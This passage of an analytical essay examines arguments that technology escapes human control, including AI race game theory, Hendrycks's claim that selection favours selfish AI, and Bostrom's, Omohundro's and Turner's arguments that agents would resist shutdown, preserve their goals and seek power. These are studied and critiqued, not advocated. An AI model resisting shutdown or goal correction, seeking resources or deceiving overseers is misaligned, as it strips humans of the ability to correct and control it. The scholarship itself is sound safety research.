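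Winner's longest test of this idea is the Soviet Union. Before and after the revolution of 1917, Lenin promised that workers would run the factories and that the division of labour would eventually disappear. He also wanted electrification, strict factory discipline and the Taylor system, an American method of timing and simplifying each movement of a worker's job. He saw no conflict between these aims. Winner judges that the Soviet Union did remarkably well by the ordinary standards of industrial states, such as output and military strength, but failed completely to abolish classes or give workers control. The work in the factories still required a hierarchy under their new owners.

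The comparison is useful because who is in charge changes while the type of technology stays much the same. It is not a controlled experiment, though. Winner himself mentions war, economic crisis, the leaders' personalities and conflicts between factions. A one-party dictatorship fighting a civil war might have ended workers' control even in a country of small workshops.

### How much the examples prove

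Winner says the five patterns are not universal. Sometimes people choose a purpose first and then build the means to achieve it, and sometimes the two are mixed. He hypothesizes that reverse adaptation becomes more important as large systems take over more of social life. A collection of good examples cannot establish this, because it is a claim about how common reverse adaptation is and how that changes over time.

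Winner knows this, and suggests working out how much of the US federal budget, or of annual consumer spending, reflects reverse adaptation and how much reflects the ordinary use of means for chosen ends. He says that carrying out such tests is not his present purpose, and turns to the theory's implications.

The test would be difficult, because someone would have to decide which category each dollar belonged to. The Price-Anderson Act shows why. Hanks and Hanks quote the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's statement that the law helped to encourage private investment in nuclear power. If Congress wanted nuclear power for its own reasons, the limit on liability was an ordinary means to a chosen end. If the industry had persuaded Congress to want it, the same law is a case of reverse adaptation. A historian could not tell which from the text of the law, and would need to know what members of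 Congress wanted before the industry began to lobby them.

Another problem is that Winner chose cases to illustrate his patterns, and several of them turned out badly for the organisations involved. NASA did look for new missions, much as he describes. But the government cancelled the last three planned Moon landings, and the agency's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975. NASA got the shuttle but not a mission to send astronauts to Mars. Winner also lists the American supersonic airliner and the anti-ballistic missile programme as similar cases. Congress stopped funding the airliner in 1971, and the United States closed its only anti-missile site in 1976, a few months after the site began full operation.

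These cases support the claim that people in large organisations look for reasons to keep them going. They give much less support to a stronger hypothesis in the same passage, that society will back a new purpose, whatever its value, if the purpose is crucial to the survival of a system that society considers important. Americans may no longer have considered NASA important enough, but to be defended on those grounds, the hypothesis needs a measure of importance other than who gets the money.

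It is also unclear how much technology has to do with this. The American charity now called the March of Dimes raised money to fight polio, then turned to birth defects a few years after the first successful vaccine appeared in 1955. It depended heavily on volunteers and small donations and was not a large technical system. If organisations of every kind look for new missions when the old ones end, size and technical complexity may not be the cause. A better test of the theory would compare many organisations that had completed their original task, to see whether the large, technically interdependent ones found new purposes more often.

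The examples do show that the common-sense belief that technologies are simply tools can be wrong in activities as important as defence and energy. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish this, but they leave open how often the belief is wrong.

### Luddism as epistemology

Winner is reluctant to offer solutions. He lists a few principles for better technology, for example that ordinary people should be able to understand it, that it should be easy to change, and that it should not make people too dependent. But he admits that his only innovation may be "to use my hat as a megaphone". Existing systems already occupy the available space and resources, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to build genuinely different ones.

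The chemist Glenn Seaborg had written that technology is not a juggernaut, because people built it and can tear it down again. Winner calls this "almost pure fantasy" as a description of what happens, but he thinks it suggests a good method. People could temporarily take a technical system apart to learn what it does for them and to them. He names the method after the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. In his account, they asked whether a machine improved the product and whether it improved the work, and they opposed any machine that failed on either count.

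Winner's own *epistemological Luddism* studies what happens when people do without a technology, and it involves no smashing. A group might agree to give up cars, television or telephones for a while, record what they missed, much as a doctor might observe a patient giving up a drug, and then decide whether they wanted the technology back and on what terms. The staff of a school or factory could disconnect part of its organisation and study the confusion that followed. *Epistemological Luddism* (2021), an essay by Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, quotes a 2020 interview in which Winner says he has often set his students a small version of the exercise, asking them to give up one technology they depend on for a week and write down what happens.

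This could provide some of the evidence the theory lacks. If a need fades after a few weeks without the product, advertising may have had a lot to do with it, while a need that persists probably reflects a deeper dependence. However, a student who gives up her phone learns mainly about her own habits and her friends' reactions, since everyone around her is still using the network. She learns very little about how telephone companies influence their regulators.

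Disconnecting a whole network would reveal more, but apraxia makes that dangerous, and Winner rules out anything that would endanger life or safety. Yet he considers the most significant version of disconnection to be no longer repairing systems as they break down. The systems he says society is struggling to prop up include water supplies and sewers, and he does not explain how a city could let its sewers fail safely.

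An unplanned experiment on that scale took place in 2020. Nordmann describes the coronavirus pandemic as "large-scale real-world experimental luddism". The pandemic grounded most airliners and emptied offices around the world for months. Many office workers afterwards chose to keep working from home part of the week, but by 2024 people were flying more than in 2019.

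## The case from AI races and selection pressure

Winner's argument applies only to organisations large enough to influence the people who nominally direct them, whereas a race can occur between just two small competitors. The *strategic* explanation of the danger is that developers cut safety measures to keep the lead, and the *selection* explanation is that the least restrained developers and systems spread fastest. Writers often conflate these explanations, but they have different consequences. A developer that cut safety measures for strategic reasons might restore them once its rivals did, whereas selection may leave no careful developers for others to follow.

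### A race between two companies

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses the strategic explanation as a mathematical model. A smaller version, with two companies and two speeds, is enough to show the incentives.

Each company values safely building the first very powerful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. If its rival builds the AI safely instead, the company gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is what Armstrong and colleagues call *enmity*. Enmity ranges from 0, where a company doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it minds losing as much as a disaster.

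Two companies are in a race, and each can be careful or fast. A fast company always beats a careful one, and companies that go at the same speed are equally likely to win. A fast winner has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each company values winning at 1, its rival winning at $1-e$, and a disaster at 0. If both are careful, each has an expected payoff of $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-e) = 1 - e/2$. If only one is fast, it can expect 0.8 and the careful one $0.8(1-e)$. If both are fast, each can expect $0.8(1 - e/2)$.

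| Enmity | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

At an enmity of 0.5, each company does better by going fast, whatever its rival does (0.80 against 0.75 if the rival is careful, 0.60 against 0.40 if the rival goes fast). So both go fast and get 0.60 each, when they could have had 0.75 by both being careful. They also run a 20 per cent risk of disaster without improving either company's chance of winning. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and it arises even though neither company has misjudged the danger.

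At an enmity of 0.3, mutual care and mutual haste are both stable, because each company does better by matching its rival. The outcome now depends on trust, since being careful is the better choice only for a company that is at least 71 per cent sure its rival will be careful.

Two companies can both stay careful as long as their enmity, $e$, is no more than twice the risk of disaster, or 0.4 in this example. With five companies the limit falls to 0.25, because each is less likely to win a careful race and so has more to gain by speeding up. Whether rivalry leads to a race depends on how much the companies mind losing, how dangerous haste is, how many of them there are, and what they believe about one another.

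### When safety comes in degrees

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of $n$ teams chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, and it then succeeds with probability $s$ or causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Capability mostly decides the race when $\mu$ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions when $\mu$ is small.

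They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is easiest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same $s$ and win with probability $1/n$. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. This has two effects:

- Its chance of winning rises by about $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ to it, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth $s(1-e)$, so the difference is $se$ and the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$.
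- Its extra risk of disaster is $\varepsilon$, but this matters only if it wins, so the expected loss is $\varepsilon/n$.

The gain and loss balance when

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or, if that is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams settle on $s = 0.5$ and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If two teams can halve their enmity, it falls to zero.

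Most people would guess these results, but the effect of information is more surprising. With two teams, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows how capable it is, 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, so a team that is only just ahead takes large risks to stay ahead.

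*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* revises this result. Developers who learn about their rivals' capabilities may find the gap too wide for a race to be worthwhile, or so narrow that each is tempted to cut corners. Publishing capabilities may therefore lower or raise the risk. The paper also finds that races are generally at least as dangerous, and often more dangerous, when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

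### Does a worse disaster make rivals more careful?

The two-company example only partly supports the expectation that developers will slow down if the possible disaster is bad enough. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and both companies value a disaster at −1 instead of 0. A company that goes fast against a careful rival now gets 0.60, less than the 0.75 it gets if both are careful, so two careful companies would stay careful.

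But if the rival is already going fast, the risk is 20 per cent whatever the company does. Even if a disaster were worth −100, the company would expect −19.4 from going fast and −19.6 from being careful. The disaster lowers both figures equally, so it can't affect the choice. Fear of a catastrophe therefore can't stop a race that is under way in this example, though it can keep one from starting.

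Economists usually expect investors to delay an irreversible investment when its outcome is very uncertain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of coming second removes much of the value of waiting, and that players who would all suffer the same catastrophe will deploy early, as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe. The assumption of shared risk matters. In an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but any accident harms only them. That might describe a company whose product fails, but not a catastrophe that would also harm careful developers.

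Other work challenges the assumption that countries must race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that a government, usually that of the United States, should try to reach artificial general intelligence before anyone else. It identifies four assumptions behind this view, including that some other country is racing or soon will be. A government that acts on this assumption gives its rivals a reason to make the same one. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Their argument is compatible with the race models. If governments think haste is very dangerous and don't much mind who wins, mutual caution is stable, and the remaining problem is whether they trust each other.

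All these conclusions depend on assumptions about what a race is like. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single finish line and count only the winner's safety, but several developers sell powerful AI at once, and one in third place could also cause an accident. They also assume that safety measures always slow development, although some precautions make a product more reliable and easier to sell. Nobody has measured enmity in an AI company. The models are useful for working out which changes would help, and they show that sensible people could end up in a dangerous race, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is.

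### Moloch and the fish farms

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, wrote about the same problem for a general audience. He calls his examples *multipolar traps*, situations in which competitors each do what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. He uses the name Moloch, from the monstrous god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. He is clear that Moloch doesn't exist, but he thinks that imagining such a system as an agent makes it easier to see how little like an agent it is.

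In one example, a thousand companies each run a fish farm on the same lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all thousand pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm uses one, each earns $700 a month.

A farmer called Steve switches off his filter. He saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while his neighbours earn $699. They notice and begin to switch off their filters too. Once 400 farmers have done so, Steve earns $600, less than the $700 he earned when everyone used a filter, and the farmers who still use theirs earn only $300. They could all sign a pact to use filters, but each would earn more if everyone signed except him.

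This is another prisoner's dilemma, with many more players. Alexander's general account of such traps includes selection as well as strategy. In an excerpt in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, he writes that once one competitor gains by giving up a shared value, the others must give it up too "or be outcompeted and replaced by the less scrupulous".

The fish farms show why choice and selection are worth separating. When Steve cheats, nothing forces his neighbours out of business. An honest farmer who doesn't mind being poorer than Steve can carry on at $699 a month indefinitely. With $k$ farms polluting, a farm with a filter earns $700 - k$ dollars, so honest farmers don't start to lose money until more than 700 others have cheated. Until then, farmers who cheat do so by choice. Selection could begin sooner only if Steve used his extra profit to undercut his neighbours or buy them out.

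This also limits the most pessimistic claim in the essay, that competition continues until people have sacrificed every value they can trade for an advantage. That would follow if competition were perfect and the smallest handicap were fatal, but most businesses have some slack, and many use it for things that don't increase their profits. Alexander accepts that things are not as bad as they could be, and gives four reasons: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy the people one is competing for, and coordination. He regards only coordination as a good reason, presumably because the others could disappear. They may, but they can still explain why things are not worse now.

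### Selection without strategy

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes the case for selection in detail. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for evolution by natural selection:

1. **Variation.** Individuals differ in their traits.
2. **Retention**, or inheritance in the biological case. New individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
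3. **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread more than others.

The conditions for natural selection don't require genes. Web browsers meet them because browsers vary, each version keeps most of the last one's code, and users download some browsers far more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet them too, because companies will adapt AI systems to different jobs, build new ones from old ones, and copy whichever work best.

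He then asks which traits will spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while another tells its agents only not to get caught. The second company's agents have all the legal options plus some illegal ones, so they can do slightly better on average even if they rarely break the law. Or suppose one system is easy to switch off, while a firm relies on another so heavily in its daily work that nobody dares to switch it off. The second system is more likely to be running next year, even if, like a virus, it has no desire to survive.

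Hendrycks calls such traits "selfish", meaning that they help a system spread at the expense of others, intentionally or not. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, because competition will weaken the precautions that might have prevented it.

How fast this happens depends on how long a generation lasts. Suppose one agent in a hundred is lax about the law, and users copy lax agents 10 per cent more often than strict ones. Lax agents become the majority after 49 generations. That takes about twelve years if each generation is a major new model released every three months, but it might take weeks if each is a small adjustment to an agent already in use. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become very short, especially once AI systems are building their successors.

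The three conditions show that selection will occur but not that it will win. Hendrycks refers to the *Price equation*, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It is usually written

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $z$ is the trait and $w$ is the number of copies an individual leaves. The first term is the effect of selection, that is, of some variants leaving more copies than others. The second is the effect of changes between an original and its copy.

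If half of all agents are lax and they again leave 10 per cent more copies, selection alone raises their share from 50 to about 52.4 per cent in one generation. But engineers can test the copies and correct some of the lax ones, which is a change of the second kind. They need to correct only one lax copy in 22 to keep the share at 50 per cent. If they correct more, laxness declines even though selection favours it. So Hendrycks has to show that bad traits spread faster than people can find and remove them, not just that they spread.

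His historical evidence doesn't settle this. He points out that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The systems that replaced such programs learn from experience or from huge amounts of text, and their makers don't fully understand them. Researchers did give up transparency for performance, which is an example of competition eroding something useful for safety, but an opaque system is not necessarily a selfish one.

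Hendrycks's definition of selfishness makes this gap easy to miss. He says an AI system that puts someone out of work often counts as selfish, even if it intends nothing. By this standard, Cartwright's power loom was also selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AI. This broad meaning makes it easy to show that selfish technologies spread, but the frightening conclusion depends on a narrower meaning, in which AI systems deceive people and resist control.

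### Breeders and their competitors

An obvious objection is that AI developers are more like dog breeders than like natural selection. Wolves evolved traits that helped them survive and reproduce. Lewontin's three conditions also hold for dog breeding, but people chose which dogs to breed for their own purposes, and most dogs are friendly. Developers likewise decide which models to train, release and build on, and they can discard any that behave badly.

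Breeders can select only for what they notice, though. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Hendrycks argues that a system that merely appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful, and that people who train a model to give answers they approve of may end up rewarding flattery. A 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou gives this some support. According to its abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, misaligned behaviour emerged from competition between language models for customers, voters and social media users, without anyone having to ask for it. But the problem is what developers reward, and a developer with no competitors could make the same mistake.

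Hendrycks's main reply is that breeders have competitors. Even if some developers build AI that cares about people, others will build AI that doesn't, and he expects the second kind to outcompete the first. If customers prefer an agent that cuts corners, a developer that refuses to sell one will lose money to a developer that agrees. Eventually, most of the remaining breeders will be breeding for whatever sells. Hendrycks says this would not happen if a single trustworthy company discovered how to build human-level AI and supplied it to everyone so cheaply that nobody else bothered to compete. Its researchers' intentions would then shape nearly all AI, but he finds this scenario highly improbable.

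This reply depends on how strongly the market selects among developers, and selection may not be very strong at present. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so one lucky discovery or one stubborn chief executive can matter more than a small competitive advantage. Failing companies also take a long time to close, especially when investors will cover their losses for years. But selection can also work inside a company that survives. A board can quickly replace a cautious manager, and staff who object to a decision can leave, so those who remain are less likely to object.

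By the same reasoning, the breeder comparison would hold if a government imposed the same rules on every breeder. None would lose business by following them, so their purposes would matter again. Hendrycks agrees that coordination on an unprecedented scale could remove the competition that natural selection depends on, and recommends regulation for much the same reason.

### Pressure on safety commitments

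Developers' written safety policies provide some evidence of these pressures, since a company that changes its policy usually explains why. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated that April, is a policy on AI capabilities that could contribute to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It requires safeguards before OpenAI releases such a model. It also considers what should happen if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements, but only if

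- doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", but Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism.

The clause has a sensible argument behind it, since keeping a dangerous capability out of one more product may protect nobody if that capability is already freely available. But if every developer adopted the clause, one careless company could release a dangerous model, and all the others could then lower their safeguards until they were only slightly better than that company's. The clause would prevent them from going any lower, but the least careful developer would have set the standard for the rest. Each developer could also truthfully say that its own contribution to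 the overall risk was small.

In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic says it removed its promise to pause in response to "a collective action problem". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic changed its policy because of what it expected its rivals to do. It wrote in that document that a situation in which it paused and careless rivals overtook it "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. The change is a clear case of strategic choice rather than selection, since natural selection has no foresight.

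The commitments that replaced the promise also resemble the race models. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a long lead can likewise be careful without losing the race. If all the relevant competitors can show that they have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, and will delay if necessary. A company in the two-company example would make the same choice at an enmity of 0.3. The appendix contains no commitment to delay if rivals are close behind and careless.

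A company's explanation of its own decision is not conclusive. A company may cite rivalry to justify what it wanted to do anyway, and Anthropic also says it had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid. The new commitments make the explanation easier to test. If competitors adopted strong and visible safety measures and Anthropic failed to match them, it would be hard for Anthropic to keep blaming them.

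Some events in 2026 count against the race argument. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described plans for stronger security and monitoring. The company had recently had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing and that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of the framework had already said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. This gives someone who believes the race argument less reason to be suspicious that the company was rewriting a rule just as it began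 to bind.

A developer that gives up this much is not behaving like a company in the example that goes fast whatever its rival does. It may think that the danger has grown, that customers and governments will punish another breach, or that it can withstand the delay. All of these fit the strategic explanation, because each changes the payoffs. Under the selection explanation, OpenAI would run into trouble later if less careful rivals used the time to take its customers.

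## The case from convergent subgoals

A developer with no rivals could not lose a race or be replaced by a competitor. The argument from convergent subgoals would still apply to any AI it built, because the argument concerns what a capable agent would need to reach its goal.

### From drives to convergent subgoals

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). By "drives" he means tendencies that AI systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) uses the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't play, and a reason to break into other machines, because more computing power could improve its play. It doesn't need to fear death or dislike people to have these reasons. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro,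 2016), he says his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about switching off, although adults in his audiences had stood up and screamed at him.

The harder part of Omohundro's argument is explaining why AI systems would reason like this. Economists describe preferences with a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number. They call an agent rational if it maximises *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. An agent that breaks this rule can waste resources by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever. Omohundro thinks that competition removes only the mistakes that rivals can currently exploit, but that a system able to rewrite itself would look for all its mistakes in advance.

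The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more cautious about this step. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), he points out that an agent has little reason to correct its inconsistent beliefs if it never expects to meet anyone who could exploit them. His version of the argument relies on two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends, so a very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some intermediate goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

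Bostrom discusses five of these convergent subgoals:

- *Self-preservation.* An agent that still exists next year can act next year to bring its goal about.
- *Goal-content integrity*, or keeping its final goal unchanged. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later.
- *Cognitive enhancement.* Better reasoning and information usually lead to better decisions.
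- *Technological perfection.* Better technology gets more of what the agent values out of the same inputs.
- *Resource acquisition.* Matter, energy, space and time are useful for almost any project.

Goal preservation is the least intuitive of the five. Suppose an agent that values only paperclips learns that its owner plans to make it value staples instead. The agent has a reason to resist because, judged by its current goal, the plan is bad: it would lead to fewer paperclips. Bostrom considers this subgoal more fundamental than survival for software, because software can copy itself and a copy with the same goal would pursue it just as well. Winner's organisations do the reverse when they keep their staff and equipment and look for a new purpose. Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent might, for example, adopt a goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to make deals.

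*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, rejects the subgoal of goal preservation. It argues that abandoning a goal does not make an agent fail to take the means to any goal it has, because the agent pursues the old goal before the change and no longer has it afterwards. This is a good point about what counts as irrational, but the paperclip agent decides whether to allow the change while it still values paperclips. If it chooses by expected utility, it will compare the two futures by the number of paperclips in them.

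Technological perfection is the subgoal closest to Ellul's technique, since both involve searching for more efficient methods. Bostrom, however, measures efficiency against the values of a particular agent. He says the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good instrumental reasons, because the looms made their skills worthless. Ellul's automatism treats the most efficient method as the same for everyone, which excludes this possibility.

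Bostrom's case for unlimited resource acquisition is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Even one that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that it had made 32, if it had nothing better to do with them. Rivals would weaken the case because they might already own the resources or fight back. So ending the race between developers would remove one danger but might leave a superintelligence without rivals, which is the situation where Bostrom expects the most expansion.

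### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version presented in 2021) formalizes part of this argument. It uses a *Markov decision process*, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and ask which actions are optimal as the rewards vary.

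They define the power an agent has in state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\operatorname{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

where $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent could collect from $s$ onwards, $R(s)$ is the reward for being there already, and $\operatorname{E}$ is the average over possible reward functions. In other words, power is the ability to do well whatever the goal turns out to be. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3.

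The main theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, and it compares the states where the agent could end up in the long run. It covers every possible way of rearranging any reward function's rewards among the states. If one set of long-run destinations contains a copy of another, the larger set is the better choice in at least as many arrangements as the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so for most arrangements the best policy avoids it. In the game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even those unrelated to the game's score.

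The theorem does not show that more power is always better. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the move that gives an agent more power is the best first move for only a third of random reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest. They conjecture, but do not prove, that an agent would gather resources at the expense of others. They also state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

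### A case with three end states

Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of three states, one of which is shutdown. The three rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. The agent knows the rewards and can reach any of the states without losing any reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent avoids shutdown with probability 2/3. With $n$ states besides shutdown, that probability is $n/(n+1)$, or 9/10 when $n = 9$.

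Rearranging a single set of rewards gives the same result. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three states, and shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them. The agent usually prefers another state because two of the three states are not shutdown, not because it has a special dislike of shutdown.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, though. Suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Developers might train the agent to value shutdown at 0.9. Alternatively, the reward for shutdown might stay random, but resisting shutdown might reduce the agent's reward by 0.5. The table gives the chance that the agent avoids shutdown.

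| Other end states | Random rewards, no cost | Shutdown worth 0.9 | Resisting costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 19% | 21% |
| 9 | 90% | 61% | 40% |

Training and costs both make a large difference. Extra options weaken the effect of training, because with nine other states there is a good chance that at least one is worth more than 0.9. The cost, however, lowers the figure by 46 percentage points with two other states and by 50 with nine.

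This calculation still leaves out most of what training does. Developers try to reward useful behaviour rather than drawing rewards at random, and training that affects how an agent values shutdown also affects how it values everything else. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, although they think it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. A trained system may not even pursue reward, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the past, which might leave the system with habits and no overall goal.

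### Useful things that agents don't pursue

Critics have focused on the step from "this would be useful" to "the agent will pursue it". The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an AI sent to fetch milk as quickly as possible would be irrational to gather resources first.

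Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, identifies a second gap. Even if many agents pursue some power, the argument for catastrophe requires them to pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without obliterating every competitor. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios usually involve an agent with one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function.

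These examples show that wanting power doesn't make an agent ruthless. But Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of his other values, so the dispute now depends on whether AI systems will have such values too. He is fairly optimistic that they will. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This answer is good evidence that language models understand such instructions better than the simple game-playing systems in older examples, one of which learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. But it is much weaker evidence of how a model would act during a long task in which nobody asks it a moral question.

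Thorstad's best objection to the theorem is a case he calls Dreamland, in which he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. In the example above, if there were two working states and eighteen Dreamland states, the agent would go to Dreamland with probability 9/10. If the counting argument is sound, developers could make AI safe by adding a large enough Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is the wrong way to predict its behaviour, including in the original argument.

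Defenders could reply that people build AI to affect the outside world, and that none of the sheep-counting states affect it. Active states can differ in ways that matter to many goals, such as whether a disease gets cured. This seems right, but it replaces complete ignorance about the agent's goals with an assumption about what they concern. The 9/10 figure then depends on how many meaningfully different results the agent could produce, and nobody knows how to count those.

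Gallow makes the probabilistic claim precise in a different way. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random, with no bias towards any outcome. In a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, her desires are equally likely to favour either one. The figure in the example is 2/3 because the agent there gets to choose again after staying on. If a fair coin instead decided which of the two other states it entered, its expected reward for staying on would be the average of two random numbers, which is higher than the reward for shutdown only half the time.

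Gallow finds three biases in Sia's choices. She tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. The biases can conflict. A new and disruptive agent might have more choices if it survived, but its survival could make the future less predictable. When a critic asked him about a particular decision, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger. A fair objection is that a choice between two arbitrary acts doesn't resemble acquiring resources, which is supposed to make later acts more effective.

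### How much of the thesis survives

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He defines power by the *lotteries* an agent can bring about, meaning the probabilities it can give to final outcomes. If one option makes available every lottery that another does, and more, an expected-utility maximiser with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option expands the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and may even accept some risk to gain that sort of power. With a little idealisation, survival usually increases an agent's power, because an agent that survives could still do nothing.

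But few real choices are so clear-cut, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank the options in all the others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first option, which guarantees it an outcome it likes, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Without knowing anything about the agent's goals, we can't say which option gives it more power in a sense that predicts its choice.

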